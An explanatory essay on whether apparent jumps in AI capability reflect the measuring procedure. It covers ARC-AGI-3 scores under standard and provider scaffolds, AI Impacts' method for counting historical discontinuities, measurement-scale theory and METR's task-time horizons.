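# Whether Jumps in AI Capability Depend on How They Are Measured

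## What is measured when an AI system is tested

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers or actions. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new system, independent testers use them to rank systems, and forecasters extend past trends to estimate future scores. Occasionally a score rises much faster than expected from earlier scores, and observers describe this as a leap or discontinuity in what AI can do.

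Whether a jump in a test score shows a jump in capability depends on what the score measures. A test always involves more than the trained network at the centre of an AI system. Somebody has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as success, write the software that carries the network's output to the test and back, and limit what the run may cost. Changing any of these can change the score even if the network stays the same. A sudden gain in the score may therefore come from the test rather than the network, and the test may also miss a real gain.

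### One test, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, turn-based puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in late March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions, watch what changes on the screen, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve all of the games. The news site The Decoder reported at launch that every frontier model (the most capable models at the time) scored below 1%.

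Eight months later, whether the leading models had nearly mastered the test depended on the software around them. ARC Prize runs models in two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, switches on the memory features that each company designed for its own model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard setup, 81.2%.

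| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter score for Fable 5.2 is inferred. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the model at 97.72% without naming the setup, but this is so far above its standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapter.

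Which model leads depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra by about eleven points on one setup, and Astra is ahead by about two on the other. The setup also affects whether models differ much at all. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are some thirty points apart on the standard setup, but only a fraction of a point apart with the adapter.

The measured gain over time also depends on the setup. The *Results* page lists GPT-5.6, released on July 9, 2026, at 7.78%, and GPT-6, released on September 2, at 99.95%, but the earlier score comes from the standard setup and the later one from the adapter. ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the standard setup, so the like-for-like gain over those eight weeks is about 55 points, not 92. About two-fifths of the apparent rise therefore came with the change of software. The remaining gain is still very large, and ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable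 step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI on this point because it had advertised the higher figure, though ARC Prize had published both on the day of the launch.

### The parts of a measuring procedure

The model is the trained network. The scaffold is the software that lets the model act: its prompts, memory, tools, retries and any helper agents. Many writers, including ARC Prize, call the scaffold a "harness". The scaffold is part of the measuring procedure, which also includes the tasks, the scoring rule, the spending limit and the number of attempts.

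Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the bundle as an equation. With most of the subscripts left out, it runs:

$$Y = h(\theta;\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the score, *θ* is whatever the model itself brings to the test, *h* is a particular version of the benchmark, *p* is the prompts and scaffold, *r* is the resources the model may use, *j* is the judge or scoring procedure, and *ε* is chance error. Costa does not estimate any of these quantities. The equation only lists them, but the list is useful because a rise in *Y* is evidence of a rise in *θ* only if the benchmark and everything else in the brackets stayed the same, or if someone has corrected for the changes.

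ARC-AGI-3 has several sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set for testing commercial models, whose makers agree not to retain the data, and a more closely guarded private set for its yearly competition. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI examined most closely, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. Yet ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder and expects lower scores on them. Results from different sets should not be plotted on one line. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 for an open model inside an elaborate scaffold, but that figure comes from the competition's leaderboard, so it should not be plotted with these scores either.

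ARC-AGI-3 scores systems on how few actions they take as well as on whether they finish levels. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it took the median number of actions among the players who finished. A system that needs more actions than that median loses credit. The percentages are therefore easy to misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48%, although humans can solve the games. A player can finish a great many levels slowly and still score 48%. A rule that counted only finished levels would produce different scores and quite possibly a different history of progress, because a model that learned to finish levels inefficiently would gain a lot under that rule and little under the actual one. According to OpenAI,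 models also do not know how the test scores them, so they have little reason to limit their actions.

The scaffold caused the open quarrel. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play two-dimensional puzzle games. They found two causes in the standard scaffold. A model of this kind writes out private reasoning before it acts, but the scaffold discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the reasoning and to summarize old text, which the company calls compaction, instead of dropping it. Without retraining, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about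 a sixth as much output.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded by saying it uses one standard approach for official scores, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. In a later post, ARC Prize added that a truly general intelligence ought to manage with the minimal interface, which supplies all the information a player needs. OpenAI replied, in effect, that a test should run a model the way customers run it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, and its post ends by recommending its own paid interface. But ARC Prize also found a large difference when it ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. It has since decided to publish both results with labels because they measure different things. One shows how models compare under the same bare conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the memory its makers built for it.

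Neither setup is neutral. In the table above, the standard scaffold lowers Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points, Astra's by about 30 and Fable 5.2's by between 16 and 17, so old scores cannot be corrected for a change of scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The standard scaffold has also changed. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a post that accompanied the test of an earlier Anthropic model, ARC Prize announced a reworded prompt that more openly invited models to carry notes forward. It did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000.

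ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human players had no such help.

Spending comes next. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token budget caps how many a model may use on a task. ARC Prize sets token limits for each model and publishes them. Its policy also states a ceiling of $10,000 for a run, but every one of the Astra runs it reported in September went past that, at costs from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. Within the budget, a further setting called reasoning effort governs how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six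 levels of it:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Thinking appears to matter a great deal on this test if we look only at the left-hand column, and hardly at all if we look only at the right-hand column. Part of the explanation must be that scores close to 100% can't rise much further. But the adapter also preserves what the model has already worked out, so the model has less to work out again. Because the parts of a measuring procedure interact, an experiment that varies one of them while holding the others fixed may give a result that holds only for those fixed values.

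The last factor is the number of attempts. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once rather than average several runs. A repeat would presumably give a slightly different score. In the right-hand column, "high" beats "max" by more than a point, probably by luck, which suggests how large the difference could be. Two models a point apart near the top of the leaderboard may therefore not differ at all. The headline scores are also selected. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is the best of six runs with the adapter, and its 62.7% is the best of six without it. Other benchmarks let a system try each task many times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which can raise a score much further.

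### Performance and capability

A system's performance is what it did under one measuring procedure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 under one procedure and 100% under another. These scores don't contradict each other, just as a runner's times on sand and on a track don't. A system's capability is what it can do, which nobody observes directly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) compares this to psychology, where researchers infer intelligence or extraversion from answers to test items because no instrument measures them directly.

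Astra's perfect score shows that the model can learn these games when it has a working memory of its own reasoning. We can't conclude from the 70.3% that it fails to understand the rest of them, because a player that keeps losing its train of thought would also score badly. Perrier goes further and argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose. If that is right, it may be better to ask what Astra can do at these games with a given kind of help than to ask for its one true capability.

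Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a system to show what it can do. It includes better prompts, better scaffolds, more attempts and sometimes further training. OpenAI's two settings were elicitation in this sense, and they show that the date on which an ability seems to arrive can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% although the model had not changed. Someone who plotted scores by date without knowing about the settings would have drawn a steep rise in late July.

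A claim that AI has made a discontinuous advance, one far above what the earlier trend would predict, can be challenged on several grounds, each requiring different evidence. A scoring rule may produce a jump by giving no credit for partial progress until a system succeeds, or hide one through averaging. A rise that looks abrupt in percentage points may look steady in another unit, and there may be no fact that settles which unit is right. A spending limit may hold a score down until models become cheap enough to finish the task within it. A new scaffold may also supply some or all of a sudden gain when the model itself has not changed.

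Even when the answers to these questions are known, it is harder to decide how to interpret a jump that appears with the adapter and shrinks or vanishes without it. One could say that only the software advanced, not the model. One could equally say that the combined system became able to do something new and that, because people use models with such software, testing without the adapter was misleading.

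## What counts as a discontinuity

Someone who calls AI progress discontinuous may mean any of five things. The curve of progress may break in the strict mathematical sense. A result may be far above the earlier trend. Progress may speed up and stay faster. Capability may jump even though inputs such as computing power and research effort grew only gradually. Or a modest improvement may push a system past a threshold where its practical effect becomes much greater. Two people can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether there was a jump because they mean different things by the word.

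The strict mathematical definition doesn't help much. A function is continuous at a moment if you can keep its values as close as you like to its value at that moment by staying close enough in time. A graph of the best score so far is discontinuous at every new record, because the line is flat until a record-setting model comes out and then steps up. But you can also draw a smooth curve through the same records. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that a continuous function can describe even a "hard takeoff", the scenario in which AI passes from early systems to superintelligence almost at once.

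Strict continuity also has little to do with predictability. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* compares the rounding function with a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The rounding function jumps at regular intervals, so after a few jumps the next is easy to predict. The sigmoid is continuous, but it is notoriously hard to extrapolate without data from both sides of its midpoint. The essay suggests "regular" and "irregular" as better words, since what matters is whether future progress will resemble past progress.

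### Jumps above a trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives a usable definition of a jump in level. The research group studied past technologies to find out how often they leap ahead, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. It defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation", and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years of progress at previous rates on one occasion, and a large one is at least 100 years. The study uses "substantial" to cover both.

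The researchers first looked for technologies that might have jumped, then chose measures for them and collected historical data. At each data point they judged what the trend had been so far. They worked out how many years that trend would have needed to produce the new progress, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. If the old trend was linear, the lead over trend *L* is

$$L = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

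and if it was exponential,

$$L = \frac{\ln(x_2 / x_1)}{g} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the last two values, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are their dates, *r* is the earlier gain per year and *g* is the earlier growth rate per year. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020) works through a real case, the record span for a suspension bridge. The record grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, or about 3.8 meters a year. Two years later the George Washington Bridge beat it by more than 500 meters, an increase that would have taken over a century at the old rate.

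Whether a result counts can depend on which formula one uses. Suppose that a measure rises from 10 to 20 over ten years and reaches 40 one year later:

| Assumed shape of the old trend | Years it needs to go from 20 to 40 | Years that passed | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1 unit a year | 20 | 1 | 19 years |
| Exponential: doubling every 10 years | 10 | 1 | 9 years |
| Hyperbolic: growing without limit as year 20 approaches | 5 | 1 | 4 years |

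The result is a moderate discontinuity on the linear reading and no discontinuity on the other two. All three curves pass through the two earlier points, so those points can't show which reading is right. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a rule of thumb, which is to treat ambiguous curves as exponential and not to search for better-fitting shapes. Under that rule, the example misses the list by one year.

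The gap between linear and exponential trends is much wider for the standard-setup scores on ARC-AGI-3, which rose from below 1% in late March 2026 to 7.78% in July and then to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September. On a linear trend through the first two scores, Astra arrived about two years early. On an exponential trend it arrived less than two months early, because the score had already risen about eightfold or more between March and July, and then rose eightfold again. Three points are far too few to establish either trend, and how much a jump depends on the choice of scale is a separate problem.

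Later data sometimes show whether a trend was linear or exponential. Korzekwa's example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, when steamships held the speed record. At the time, steamship progress could have been either. Ships kept improving after the flight, and the longer record looks linear, which puts the flight about 500 years ahead of the trend. But a forecaster in 1919 could reasonably have assumed exponential growth and would then have been off by far fewer years. So the size of a jump also depends on whether the aim is to describe what happened or to judge how surprised people should have been.

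### How common large jumps have been

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. (*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which announced the findings, gives the number as 37 at the start and 38 in its summary.) Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and fifteen had a large one. Many of the old trends were so noisy or sparse that a departure from the researchers' best guess was not very surprising, so the researchers also judged which discontinuities clearly broke with an established trend and called these "robust".

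| | Moderate | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 49 | 39 | 88 |
| Robust discontinuities | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because a single event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten of those events produced a large, robust discontinuity: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Neither of the AI trends in the sample, chess ratings and error rates in image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years.

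The researchers treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A random sample of technologies would presumably show fewer. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and asking on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The bound is loose because they covered some trends for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

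The total also depends on which curve is fitted to past progress. Two measures of British warship size contributed seventeen moderate discontinuities, about a fifth of the total, under the usual assumption of linear or exponential growth, but they contribute none if growth is assumed to be hyperbolic. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of the usual trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend reaches unlimited size by the late 1860s, so the ship's lead over it could hardly have been longer.

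The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. The telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump of more than 2,000 years in the speed of sending 140 characters across the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have gone faster by ship. Across the study, 73 of the 88 discontinuities came from 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. Six other trends, which tracked roughly how well a product did its job, had two discontinuities in total, neither large. If AI is similar, scores on narrow tests should jump more often than broad measures of usefulness.

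A ten-year threshold also suits slow technologies better than fast ones. If a measure doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, around seven months ahead of trend on a combined index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. This is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but seven months may be a long time for people defending computer networks.

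### Changes of slope

A jump in level may be a one-off. For roughly forty years after the *Great Eastern*, nobody built a bigger ship by many measures. A lasting change in slope, however, keeps widening the gap between the new path and the old one. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the rate rose to 164. Yet when AI Impacts compared each record with average progress since the start, it found no jump worth even ten years of progress at that average rate, because the new records came so close together. When it instead split the history into separate linear trends, it found four moderate jumps.

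Grace counted a fairly sharp change of slope in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. AI Impacts' method also makes jumps and changes of slope somewhat hard to separate, because it starts a new trend once two fast results in a row suggest faster growth. After that, progress at the same pace no longer counts as a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress on several measures sped up in 2024. That is a claim about slope, and it needs different evidence from a claim about one remarkable model.

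Either kind of claim requires choosing how much history to extrapolate from. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so extrapolating from the eighteenth would have missed the industrial revolution. Someone who extrapolated from a longer history of repeated accelerations might have been less surprised.

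### Thresholds

The 1919 flight was a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic because it added sixteen years of improvements in airplane speed to the record at once. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record ocean liner of 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But planes could not make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so the transatlantic record did not reflect their earlier gains in speed.

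Gradual technical progress can therefore produce a sudden practical effect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The group is skeptical that such thresholds often produce jumps in value. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of guns might then jump without a jump in what buyers got for their money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness.

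The argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and have time to spend money on getting closer to it. AI Impacts says it does not know how well the evidence supports this argument. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin applies the contrary view to AI, arguing that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact. Wiblin also argues that there are no good benchmarks for the ability that worried people most, finding serious unknown flaws in important software.

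### Where the definitions strain

AI Impacts' way of measuring discontinuities doesn't work for quantities that start at zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters (a particular brand) in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because there had been no earlier progress, this counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, since every quantity that starts at zero must rise above it at some point.

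That exclusion could hide something important if the first version of a new technology already does a great deal. The first airplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, though it did not fly very far, fast or high. AI Impacts replies that if the new ability matters, it should also produce a jump in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. A new AI benchmark on which every model scores near zero is much like the count of one brand of scooter, so a steep first rise on it means more if scores on older, broader tests also rise.

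Release timing causes a different problem, because outsiders see progress only when a company releases a model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, imagines that every other company gives up while Anthropic has one far better model. If Anthropic releases it all at once on January 1, 2027, a graph of how many times a new model has taken the top rank goes up by one. If Anthropic instead releases a hundred small upgrades leading up to the same model, the graph goes up by a hundred, and the same half-year looks like an unprecedented burst of progress.

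Lewis's example uses a graph of ranks. On a graph of scores the appearance is reversed, so progress looks sudden when it comes in one release and gradual when it is spread over a hundred. The AI Impacts formula partly corrects for this by subtracting the time that has passed. If a hundred years' worth of expected progress arrives at once after a hundred years without any, the lead over trend is zero. The correction is weaker when there are few earlier points, because one late release among them lowers the measured rate of progress and makes the next result look further ahead of trend.

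Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on which companies' models it is compared with. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relays an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend among Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies, because Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Both trends could still be right for different purposes. A jump within one company may be evidence about that company's methods, while the best model from any company better indicates what AI can do at a given date.

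A more general objection is that whether growth looks continuous depends on the timescale. The record height for a human structure took about seven thousand years to rise from five meters to thirteen, and then five successive Egyptian pyramids raised it to 146.5 meters within about a century. That last increase looks like a single vertical line on a graph of all history but a series of steps on a graph of that century. A daily record of construction would show the pyramids rising stone by stone.

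Whether progress was continuous has no single correct answer, because it depends on the interval between measurements. The question is still meaningful, because the purpose of measuring can determine which interval to use. For example, a developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities at every tenfold increase in computing power needs to know how much those abilities can change between tests. A smooth rise that happens entirely between two tests is as bad for the developer as a true break.

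### Jumps relative to inputs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. One of its five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Because the interval is measured in inputs rather than time, the assumption places no limit on progress per year. If AI systems take over AI research, capabilities might shoot up within months, but the assumption could still hold because the amount of research would have shot up too.

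Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in capability, so they plan to test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes as they appear. They prepare for abilities that could plausibly arrive over the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. They argue that adequate protection would become impractical if any ability could appear at any time.

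A sudden gain in capability is tolerable if it doesn't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step, if such gains are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense, and if each is confined to a narrow ability. The last condition matters because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still lack other abilities it would need to do serious damage.

Shah and colleagues report that scores averaged over many tasks have been fairly predictable from computing power, although the error in one study they cite reached 20 percentage points over a tenfold increase. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% on a single task, and the two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computing power. Such emergent abilities may be partly due to the scoring rule. Shah and colleagues also cite the AI Impacts work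 as evidence that large jumps are rare in technologies that people try hard to improve.

The AI Impacts figures support the assumption only indirectly, because they measure jumps over time and the assumption concerns jumps relative to inputs. For example, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives, so the jump from nuclear weapons would look smaller plotted against spending, though perhaps still large. Grace also concluded that discontinuities were more common than expected, though still not very common, and that large, robust ones accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend.

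The assumption is also harder to test than a claim about dates. Research effort, unlike computing power, has no agreed unit, and it is even harder to measure once AI systems do part of the work. After a surprising result, someone can usually argue that effort rose more than outsiders knew. Testing would be easier if developers stated in advance how they measure effort and how large a departure from trend would count as evidence against the assumption.

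Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of scaling keep the scaffold fixed while varying the size of the model, and that larger jumps might appear if the scaffold improved too. A company chooses when to introduce its own scaffolds. But if outsiders discover a technique that works through ordinary paid access, users everywhere could gain new abilities from a model already on sale before anyone had tested its safety with that technique.

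## What survives a change of scale

How far ahead of trend a result looks can depend on the shape you assume for the old trend. More generally, to say how big a jump was, or that progress sped up, you need a vertical axis on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of whatever you are measuring. Most AI scores aren't guaranteed to have this property, but some claims about jumps don't need it.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

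In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information recorded. On an ordinal scale the numbers give only order, so any change that keeps the order preserves that information. An interval scale also has equal units. You can move its zero and change the size of its unit, replacing *x* with *mx* + *c* for some positive *m*, but you can't stretch one part of the scale more than another. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so you can change only the size of the unit.

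Temperature can illustrate all three. Someone who can only feel which of two baths is hotter has an ordinal scale. Celsius is an interval scale: the rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half the rise from 100 to 120, and it is still half when converted to Fahrenheit. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero and on which 2°C is less than half a percent hotter than 1°C.

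A benchmark score is a valid ratio scale for the share of tasks completed. But people seldom care about that share for its own sake, as Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. They care about an ability such as software engineering, and the score may only rank models by that ability. Someone who answers six out of ten maths questions correctly is probably better at maths than someone who answers four, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

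### What a rescaling preserves

Suppose we replace every score *y* on a graph of scores over time with *g*(*y*), where *g* is continuous and strictly increasing. Taking logarithms is the usual example. The order of the scores stays the same, so the same models hold the record on the same dates. Whether the curve is strictly continuous also stays the same, because the rescaling can shrink a gap but can't close one or create one.

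The time lag between two observed series from the same test also survives. If one company's models reach 40% nine months after another's, the lag is still nine months when the scores are converted to another scale. If neither series has a point at exactly 40%, you have to interpolate, and a straight line between two points on one scale is curved on another. The resulting error can't be larger than the gaps between releases.

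The relative size of two gains does not survive. Take three scores of 10, 20 and 40, a year apart:

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 10 | 20 | Speeding up |
| log₂ *y* | 1 | 1 | Steady |
| −100/*y* | 5 | 2.5 | Slowing down |

The scores fall in the same order on all three scales. If that order is all the scores measure about ability, there is no fact here about whether ability accelerated.

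An abrupt change of slope is sturdier. Suppose that the curve passes through the level *y* with slope *s*₁ just before and *s*₂ just after. Rescaling multiplies both slopes by *g*′(*y*), the slope of the rescaling at that level. As long as this has one value and isn't zero, it cancels:

$$\frac{g'(y)\,s_2}{g'(y)\,s_1} = \frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

So if progress suddenly becomes five times as fast on one scale, it does the same at that moment on every scale that is smooth there. But if *g* itself bends sharply at *y*, it multiplies the slopes before and after that point by different amounts, so rescaling can remove a real bend or add one to a straight line. This might happen where a test joins an easy set of tasks to a harder one, which is roughly what Lewis suspects about the apparent speed-up of 2024.

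The lead over an extrapolated trend can change when the scale changes. Unlike a lag between two observed series, it depends on a hypothetical continuation of the old curve, and a continuation that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI progress in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the AI system typically takes several times less.

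The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs the model in a scaffold six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. The current suite dates from January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

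METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amount to saying that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when *t* = *h*, and *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so the formula treats every doubling of task length alike. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that *β*, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have about a 12% chance of completing a ten-hour task.

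Among tasks about as long as its horizon, a model can consistently succeed at some and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

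METR's figures from early 2026 put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, at 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this minor version upgrade would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI, because the 426-minute step between the two models is larger than the 293 minutes between Opus 4.5 and zero.

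In doublings, the step is log₂(719/293), or about 1.3. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so more than six doublings separate GPT-4 from Opus 4.5. The comparison comes out the other way round:

| | In minutes | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (about 32 months) | 289 | 6.2 |
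| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (about 2.5 months) | 426 | 1.3 |
| Lead of Opus 4.6 over the earlier trend | about 45 months | about 4 months |

The last row is calculated with AI Impacts' formula, using a straight line through GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 as the earlier trend. Opus 4.6 arrived nearly four years ahead of that trend on one axis and four months ahead on the other, although both axes show the same three measurements.

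On any curve that doubles every six months, the latest seven months add more than all the earlier months combined, so Opus 4.6 isn't a special case. For the same reason, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about thirty times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, by Lewis's figures.

The figures are also rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon were known exactly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could be anything from a tenth of a doubling to nearly four doublings. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving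 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Equal multiples and equal gains

Counting in doublings removes the absurd comparison, but it assumes that every doubling is worth the same. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula makes the difficulty of a task for AI rise in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed any smooth curve that never falls. In the simpler of their two versions,

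$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where *p*ⱼ(*t*) is system *j*'s chance of success on a task of length *t*, *α*ⱼ is the system's ability, and *f* converts human time to difficulty in the same way for every system.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task in METR's suite that takes a person half an hour was barely harder for these systems than one that takes two minutes. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability can also move a system's horizon across the whole flat stretch, which would look like a jump on a graph of horizons.

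The curved versions predicted held-out results better than the straight one on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's generation. For individual systems the difference was usually too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide. So the analysis gives no particular reason to discount the 1.3 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But it makes extending the scale to tasks of a week or a month look risky, because those tasks may fall on another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

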